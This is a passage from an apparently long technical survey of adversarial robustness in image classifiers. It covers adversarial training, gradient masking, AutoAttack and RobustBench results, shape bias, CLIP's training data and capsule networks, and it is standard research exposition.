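$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\Pi$ moves the picture back within the permitted limit whenever a step takes it outside.

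Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built this attack into training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. They looked for weights that make the average worst-case error small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the attacker's inner maximum low. On CIFAR-10, the training program attacked each batch of images with seven steps of projected gradient descent, adjusted the weights to reduce the error on the attacked images, and attacked the next batch using the new weights.

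If the inner search always found the true maximum, a low enough error would guarantee that no permitted change to those pictures could fool the network. But gradient descent can miss the maximum. To see by how much, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended in different places but at nearly the same error, which suggests that points with much higher error are rare, or at least hard to reach by following gradients.

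Their wide CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 56.1% under a single-step attack, so testing with only the single-step attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

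Whether adversarial training made a network resistant depended on the network's size and the strength of the training attack. A small digit network that learned well from ordinary examples gave every picture the same label after adversarial training, while larger versions of the same design learned to resist. Mądry and colleagues explain that the boundary between classes has to avoid a small box around each example, not just the example itself, so it needs a more complicated shape. When they trained with the fast one-step attack at large $\varepsilon$, the network adapted to the narrow range of pictures that attack produces and had no resistance to the repeated attack.

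### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each weight update requires several rounds of attack. Researchers proposed many alternatives, but most failed under closer testing. The usual reason was gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the model's errors in place but removes the useful gradient an attacker would follow to find them.

Multiplying a network's scores by a constant can be enough to mask its gradients. In a two-class network, the gradient of the usual error measure is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. If the correct class scores 2 points higher than the other, $p$ is about 0.88 and $1-p$ is about 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but $1-p$ shrinks to about $e^{-200}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The network then looks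 robust because the attack has no gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence in nearly this state. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and a gradient attack on the usual error measure left it at 79.7%. An attack on a measure that ignores the scale of the scores brought it down to 41.2%. (Its designers had reported 43.2%, so it had not misled them.)

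Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly, within the attack limits specified for each defence. They describe three forms of masking and a way to overcome each.

- Shattered gradients. A step such as cleaning up the picture has no usable gradient. The attackers ran the step normally but computed the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged, which is roughly true because a cleaned picture resembles the original.
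- Random gradients. The defence alters the picture or the network at random, so any one gradient is unreliable. The attackers averaged over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients. The defence passes the picture through a long loop of computation, which makes the gradient uselessly small or large. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables so that they could avoid differentiating through the loop.

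Four of the seven defences ended at 0% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which does not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of gradient masking. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats a repeated one, if an attacker who can't see inside the network beats one who can, or if random guessing finds errors that gradients miss. It is also likely if a larger limit on the perturbation doesn't make attacks more successful, or if attacks with no limit sometimes fail, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness, although gradients can be masked without producing them.

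By 2020 nearly all researchers who proposed a new defence tested it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen recent defences and broke all of them using existing tools. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline. In the original tests, some researchers had reused an attack built for an older defence, while others had maximised a quantity that could be high even when the network's answer was still right. Several defences that included adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone, because they masked the gradient and so weakened the attacks used in training.

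One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. The defence's designers intended this effect and reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The figure on the RobustBench leaderboard is now 7.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks need expert tuning for each defence and that nobody can automate them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since tested whether language models can break published image defences on their own. Its designers judged this hard but not intractable for models at the time.

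### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An automatic test can still expose many weak defences. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

- A version of projected gradient descent that uses the ordinary error measure and sets its own step size. It begins with large steps. If too few of them raise the error, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
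- The same search with a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, run against nine wrong classes in turn.
- An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and never uses a gradient.

The measure in the second attack guards against the multiplication trick. In its basic form it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

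where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the measure stays the same. It turns positive when the answer becomes wrong.

The table shows why one attack is not enough to test a defence. It gives Croce and Hein's results, in per cent, for five CIFAR-10 defences with changes of about 8/255.

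| Defence | Clean | Robust, as reported | Usual error measure | Scale-free measure | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Level-set control | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
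| Altered loss function | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

The three gradient-based attacks agree closely on the adversarially trained network, but at least one of them fails badly on each of the other networks. Random search beats all three attacks on k-winners-take-all, which is one of the warning signs.

Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The most robust models all used some variant of adversarial training, and the ten best on CIFAR-10 lost fewer than five points each.

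RobustBench, a leaderboard introduced by Croce and colleagues, lists AutoAttack scores and records a lower figure when somebody finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 its top CIFAR-10 entry had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The model is a very large convolutional network, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' model ranked 79th with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to its original score. An ordinary network with no defence had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

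Masking still occurs among the top-ranked models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names a different model as the most robust, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That model is the leading network plus an operation called MeanSparse, which flattens small deviations in the network's internal values. When attackers substituted a usable gradient for that operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done with other defences in 2018, the model's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. Another CIFAR-10 network scored 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it under the adapted attack. On the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the corresponding figures were 42.66% and 42.25%. MeanSparse's apparent gains may therefore have come entirely from masking.

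The leaderboard has barely changed recently. In June 2026 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same CIFAR-10 model in first place, and Bunzel notes that the newest entries date from 2024. This may partly reflect a loss of interest, since *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, describes attention shifting to language models. It also calls progress slow even on small perturbations, which it regards as a toy problem. However, progress elsewhere does not always show on the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points with a standard transformer and a very large web dataset.

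### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best ordinary classifier of any design exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because that classifier may have a better architecture or far more training data. For 90 of the 186, Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The table gives the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points.

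| Test and permitted change | Models with an exact match | Mean loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line length 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | gain of 0.4 to loss of 20.5 |

These means combine early models with recent ones. The ordinary figures also come from different sources and training recipes, and the choice of figure matters when the loss is small. For example, the most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 92.16%, which is 3.8 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for that architecture but only 2.6 below the ordinary version on RobustBench. Both losses are much smaller than the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues' network lost in 2017, and the newer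 model's robust accuracy is 22 points higher. But its training set also included 20 million synthetic images, so the improvement isn't due to better methods alone.

The loss could arise because adversarial training stops networks from using faint but genuine patterns in the images, or because robust boundaries are harder to learn, as Mądry and colleagues argue. Newer models lose less, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since they are often larger and trained on more images.

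### What ten years of failed defences can establish

An attacker can often reduce a network that outperforms people on clean pictures to random guessing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) takes this to suggest "a fundamental difference" in how people and machines make decisions. That is a strong conclusion, but the record of defences does show that the weakness is not superficial. Researchers have tried cleaning the input, adding randomness, combining several networks and changing the loss function, and most of these defences failed once someone attacked them properly.

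But the difference need not come from the architecture. A WideResNet-28-10 has a robust accuracy of 0% after ordinary training and 67.7% in its best adversarially trained version, which has the same layers and connections. Extra synthetic training images explain some of the improvement, but Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% on a similar network without any. The architecture can therefore represent much more robust solutions than ordinary training finds, and the training objective accounts for a large part of the failure.

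Proponents of the missing-structure claim can reply that adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training with a cap on the change to each pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. This fits the prediction that errors become rarer near the new training examples but persist further away. Even within the cap used in training, the best CIFAR-10 model loses 20 points of accuracy to changes that should not alter the right answer.

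*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* reports that the error rate follows the same power law in the size of the perturbation for deep networks, linear models and even networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. This also makes it harder to blame any particular design or dataset. However, missing structure could still be the cause, as with the linear classifier's failure on 3s and 7s, because none of these models had any of the proposed ingredients.

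The broken defences hardly tested those ingredients either. The closest of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined was a generative classifier, which picks the class that best accounts for the image instead of mapping the image directly to a label. It was broken too, but one failure is little evidence about architectures built around objects or feedback, which need their own experiments.

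## Experiments that change the training data or the scale

If a network fails because of its training images, retraining the same architecture on different images should change the failure. Several groups have tested this since 2018. Because they change the data but keep the architecture fixed, their results are better evidence about causes than a ranking of finished models.

### Texture and shape

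AlexNet's odd labels for sketches, such as "mop" for an Afghan hound, suggested that it relied on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture suggested different objects. They made the pictures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

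Ten people took the same test. They saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, and then clicked one of sixteen categories. The score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape or the texture}}$$

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9% and ResNet-50 22.1%.

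Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a random painting from a set of about 79,000. This leaves the outlines mostly intact but makes texture useless as a clue to the label. ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The test pictures were made with a different style-transfer method from the training pictures, so the network had not just learned to ignore the effects of one method. The same architecture can learn to use shape, so the bias towards texture came from the training data.

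A further experiment suggests why ordinary training produces the bias. The researchers tested a variant of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't relate distant parts of a picture. After training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of them. When trained and tested on repainted pictures, it did so for only 10%, against 79% for the full network. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet by using small patches, without learning much about shape.

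Relying more on shape made the network somewhat more robust. Training on both ordinary and repainted photographs cut ResNet-50's error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, although the training set contained none of the test's corruptions. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.6%, but further training on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%. The network trained only on repainted photographs was 60.2% accurate on ordinary ones and did worse than the standard network on blurred ones.

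### Pictures ordered like an infant's vision

Children learn to rely on shape without seeing repainted photographs. One difference between their visual experience and a network's is that newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. They used these to filter training pictures so that a network starts with a newborn's view and ends with an adult's. In their main version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life.

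The filter for contrast matters most. It splits a picture into patterns of different fineness, called spatial frequencies, and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)}$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Early in training the threshold is high, so mostly the large-scale layout of the picture survives. As $C_t$ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the fine texture returns.

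On a set of 1.5 million photographs, this training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 83% and lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points. A milder schedule gave a shape bias of 70% and raised accuracy from 63% to 65%. The method also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. When Lu and colleagues applied the filters separately, contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73% and blur alone only 41%, though each figure is from a single training run. The order of the pictures also contributed, since showing the same range of filtered pictures in random order gave a lower shape bias than showing them in order of age.

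A harder test casts doubt on the earlier success with repainted pictures. Networks must identify a hidden shape formed by the arrangement of elements in a scene. An ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 9% of the time and one trained on repainted pictures 14%, so a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can assemble a shape from scattered parts. A network given the strongest version of the infant training reached 36%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but still fell far short of people, who find the shapes easily.

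Accuracy under projected gradient descent also rose, from 11% to 39% at the strongest setting tested. Adversarial training protected well against such gradient attacks but less well against random impulse noise, and it took more than four times as much computation. The 39% may overstate robustness, since many defences that withstood a basic gradient attack later failed against AutoAttack or an attack designed for them.

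*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports greater resistance to corrupted images in networks trained on unlabelled videos of objects. Its training schedule adds smooth movement over time to the changes in colour and sharpness.

These experiments weaken one step in the argument for missing structure. They kept the layers, labels and underlying photographs the same, and changed only how clear the images were at each stage of training. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from how people's vision develops.

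### What made CLIP robust

CLIP's resistance to distribution shift was hard to explain because its builders changed so much at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive objective, which teaches the network to match related items and separate unrelated ones.

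Earlier work ruled out the number of training images as an explanation for differences in effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line relating shifted accuracy to original accuracy, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual labels. The two had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

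Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping a more varied set of images and removing nearly all the language. They took a network trained on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

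The evidence did not support the other two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, either. In more than a hundred trials with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the rise was about what replacing some answers with random guesses would produce. Models trained with several contrastive methods on ImageNet alone showed little or no effective robustness.

The kind of images CLIP was trained on accounts for most of its advantage, by elimination. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI collect varied pictures without paying people to label them. The networks in these experiments were much less accurate than CLIP, so applying the conclusion to CLIP involves some extrapolation. The experiments also don't show why the images mattered. CLIP might have learned features from them that work on unfamiliar pictures, or the images might have included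 sketches and paintings, which are supposed to be new to the networks being tested.

### Taking the drawings out of the training set

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) was a first attempt to test whether CLIP recognizes sketches mainly because its training data contains similar images. The researchers combined ImageNet with about 200 million images from LAION, removed only the closest matches to the test sketches, and retrained CLIP. They deleted about 8.3 million images, each of which resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. CLIP's accuracy on the black-and-white sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%.

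That result seemed to show real generalization, but the deletion removed only images similar to the test images. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed similar sketches of dogs but kept many sketches of other things. A version of the training set pruned against six tests at once still contained more than ten million drawings, paintings and other renditions. This domain contamination can persist after every near-copy of a test image has been removed.

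Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore set out to remove the whole category. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. Pictures that kept fine texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures such as collages as ambiguous.

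They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and kept the best one for each category. For natural images this was a CLIP network with a new output layer, and for renditions it was a method that estimates how likely a picture is to come from one collection of images rather than another. They set both to accept a picture only at a confidence level where 98% of accepted validation images were correct. This strictness discarded 64% of the 200 million images but left two fairly clean sets:

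- LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs
- LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures

The researchers used the same classifiers to clean the test sets, several of which contained many pictures of the wrong kind. Then they trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the cleaned tests, averaged over five tests of natural images and seven of renditions.

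| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. The proportions were similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that adding more photographs alone would close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on web-scale data only appear to generalize to new domains.

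The 17.8% may even be too high. The classifier for natural pictures was correct on about 95% of held-out LAION images, so nearly 3 million of the images in LAION-Natural could be other kinds of pictures.

Two other results are more favourable to CLIP. A model that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on photographs also kept all of CLIP's effective robustness on tests made of natural images, including ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions. The conclusion that CLIP's robustness is an illusion therefore applies to changes of style. However, nobody removed unusual camera angles from LAION-Natural, so the ObjectNet result could reflect a different kind of contamination.

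### How an illusion and a success can both be real

The two studies measured different things, although LAION-C appears to support the opposite conclusion. In LAION-C, the best web-trained models matched or beat the best people on distortions chosen to be rare on the web.

The experiment with LAION-Natural shows how much of a model's score on drawings depends on having seen drawings in training. It had no human baseline, used one small model design, and required a choice among up to a thousand categories. LAION-C has only sixteen categories and compares people with the strongest of many models, some far larger. It also uses distorted photographs, which keep patches of real texture and background even behind stickers or a brightness grid, while line drawings have almost none.

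Training on examples of the shift helps in both cases, since accuracy on LAION-C's distortions also rose sharply when Li and colleagues trained a model on them. A model can therefore handle a new distortion fairly well and still do much better after training on examples of it. Training on a varied collection may teach features that help with mosaics and glitches, even though models score well on sketches largely because their training data included sketches. Testing the models from the table on LAION-C would show whether training on renditions helps with other kinds of distortion.

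The missing-structure claim and the narrow-data explanation both predict that training on drawings will reduce errors on drawings, so neither study settles which is right. Their predictions differ for inputs that no training set covers, and LAION-C comes closer to testing models on such inputs than the experiment with drawings does.

### Scaling up adversarial training

More data and larger models might also protect networks against adversarial perturbations. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this goes on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255 on each pixel value. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality. One of the formulas they fitted to the results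 was

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. $E'$ remains however large both become. It depends on the quality of the synthetic images:

$$E' = E\,(1 + \text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

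FID measures how much the synthetic images differ from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. $\epsilon$ is another fitted constant, and $B'$ has the same form. With perfect images, the floor on the loss was 0.48, and the formula predicts a loss of 0.53 after $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations of training, so most of the possible improvement would have happened by then. With images from one of the better real generators, the floor was 0.56.

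The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Earlier record holders used networks too large for their datasets. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the previous record holder with 267 million. A larger run, which took more than $10^{21}$ operations, produced the model with 73.71% robust accuracy that still led the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 in 2026.

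Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, about where they estimated human performance to be. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The largest run used to fit the formula took less than a billionth of that, so this is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method, and a better method could change the curve. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that scale alone will soon solve the problem.

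### Why people lose points too

People would score only 90% because some of the changes, though chosen to be harmless, alter what the picture shows. An attack can fool a weak network with patterns that nobody notices, but a highly robust network responds to features more like the ones people use, so an attack on it often has to change those features. In pictures as small as CIFAR-10's, a change of 8/255 can be enough to make a horse stop looking like a horse. The benchmark keeps the label "horse", so anyone who reports what the picture now shows is marked wrong.

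The best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified these images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

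The human figure is rough. It comes from three people who had worked on the project, a small and unusual sample, and it assumes that they would have classified the other 7,371 images perfectly. They were right on about 64% of the images they saw. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions was about 25 percentage points higher, which still leaves more than a tenth wrong, so perhaps a third of their errors on the altered images came from pictures that were hard to begin with. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attacker optimised the changes against the network and not against people.

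The ceiling near 90% is therefore partly due to a flaw in the test. But the network also failed on 1,902 images that were still valid, about a fifth of all valid images, so invalid images explain only part of its shortfall.

### Size and data in 36 finished models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured attack success, the share of images that a model classifies correctly at first but gets wrong after they are changed. Averaged over six kinds of change, attack success was about 3.2 percentage points lower with each tenfold increase in training data and about 13.4 points lower with each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

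Those two figures can't be added together, because the larger models tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59). A formula fitted to both factors at once gives

$$\text{attack success} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights}),$$

in per cent. The effect of data almost disappears. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower attack success by about 13 points on the first estimate but only 2 on the second.

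This doesn't contradict the experiments with CLIP, where robustness depended on the kind of training images rather than their number. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the most robust model here, the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust. The apparent effect of size may also be due to other differences between the models, such as their architecture and training methods.

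The word "attack" is also misleading, because none of the changes used a network's gradients or had a limit on their size. They included random shifts in colour and brightness, overlaid geometric patterns, ImageNet-C's corruptions and a set of artistic renditions. Most of these are distribution shifts, so the results can't be compared with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trends would hold for gradient attacks.

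In a smaller test, their most informative on training data, they retrained ResNet-50 for three passes through ImageNet with a geometric pattern laid over half of the pictures. On a ten-category test with a heavier pattern, the retrained network came close to the accuracy of six people, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even when the pattern was faint. The retrained networks also coped with new arrangements, sizes and rotations of the pattern, but failed when it appeared in colours they had not been trained on.

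## Experiments that change the architecture

If networks fail because they lack an ingredient, adding it should reduce their errors even when the training data stay the same. Researchers have tried this with many of the ingredients proposed for vision. Architectures meant to learn rules over sequences are covered later, with the tests of reasoning. The results need careful interpretation because a new component usually brings other changes, such as more weights or larger filters, and a network that can represent objects and parts may not learn to do so.

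### Capsule networks

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) is the best-known attempt to build parts and wholes into a network. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, rather than the single number an ordinary unit outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt. If a digit leans a little further, its capsule's vector should change direction but keep its length.

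Each capsule $i$ predicts the output of every capsule $j$ in the next layer by multiplying its own vector $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$. Capsule $j$ adds up these predictions, or votes, and squashes the total to a length below 1:

$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i, \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

A total of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, while one of length 3 becomes 0.9. The weights $c_{ij}$ come from a procedure called routing by agreement:

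$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}, \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

Every $b_{ij}$ starts at zero, so with ten capsules in the layer above, each receives a tenth of the signal. If a vote has a scalar product of 2 with one capsule's output and 0 with the others, that capsule's share rises to $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or 45%, in the next round. After a few rounds, parts whose votes agree about the same whole should be grouped under it, forming a tree like the parse tree of a sentence.

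The relation between a part and its whole doesn't change with the viewpoint, so capsules should recognise objects from new angles without extra examples. To test this, Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and an ordinary convolutional network on handwritten digits placed at random positions on a black background, then tested them on digits that were also slightly rotated, sheared or stretched. Both networks scored 99.2% on undistorted digits. On the distorted ones, the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%.

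The convolutional network was a weak baseline because it ended in fully connected layers, which learn separate weights for every position in the image. Most image classifiers instead use global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) built a simple network with this pooling and compared it with several capsule designs, all matched on undistorted digits.

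| Network | Weights, millions | Accuracy on distorted digits, % |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, fully connected layers | 35.4 | 66 |
| Original capsule network | 13.5 | 79 |
| Capsules without routing | 13.5 | 81.8 |
| Capsules with shared matrices and routing | 7.5 | 89.0 |
| Capsules with shared matrices, no routing | 7.5 | 93.2 |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 5.3 | 94.1 |

Removing routing, which was supposed to be the main advance, raised accuracy in both pairs. Gu and colleagues attribute the original capsule network's lead to its larger filters. The old convolutional network was slightly ahead, by 64.6% to 61.4%, when both networks used 3-by-3 filters, but capsules led by nine points with 7-by-7 filters, so filter size can't be the whole explanation.

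The table somewhat supports the missing-structure claim. The first and last networks learned from the same kind of undistorted digits, and changing the architecture raised accuracy from 66% to 94%. But the structure that helped was pooling over positions, with larger filters, rather than an explicit representation of parts and wholes.

Capsule networks may never have learned the tree of parts and wholes they were designed to build. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues looked for this tree in 121 capsule architectures and found no sign of it. In one trained network, which had four layers of sixteen capsules and a final layer of ten, only about six capsules in the fourth layer ever became active. Routing in the middle layers was nearly the same for every picture, with fewer than two effective targets per capsule. The lengths of the capsules'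 vectors, which were supposed to stay constant, also changed when the picture was distorted. The network still reached 99.2% accuracy, so it had learned to recognize digits without using a tree.

Mitterreiter and colleagues trace the inactive capsules to gradients that shrink as they pass through the layers. They also report that the best capsule network reached about 60% on ImageNet, while the best conventional networks at the time scored about 90%. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites work that found every routing method then available did worse than uniform or random routing. Capsules are therefore a failed implementation of parts and wholes, so their results don't show whether a working one would make networks less brittle.

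Early reports also credited capsule networks with resistance to adversarial perturbations. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, compared capsule and convolutional networks of equal clean accuracy by measuring how much each of four attacks had to change the input to fool them. All four attacks needed larger changes to fool the capsule networks on handwritten digits, but three of the four needed smaller changes on CIFAR-10.

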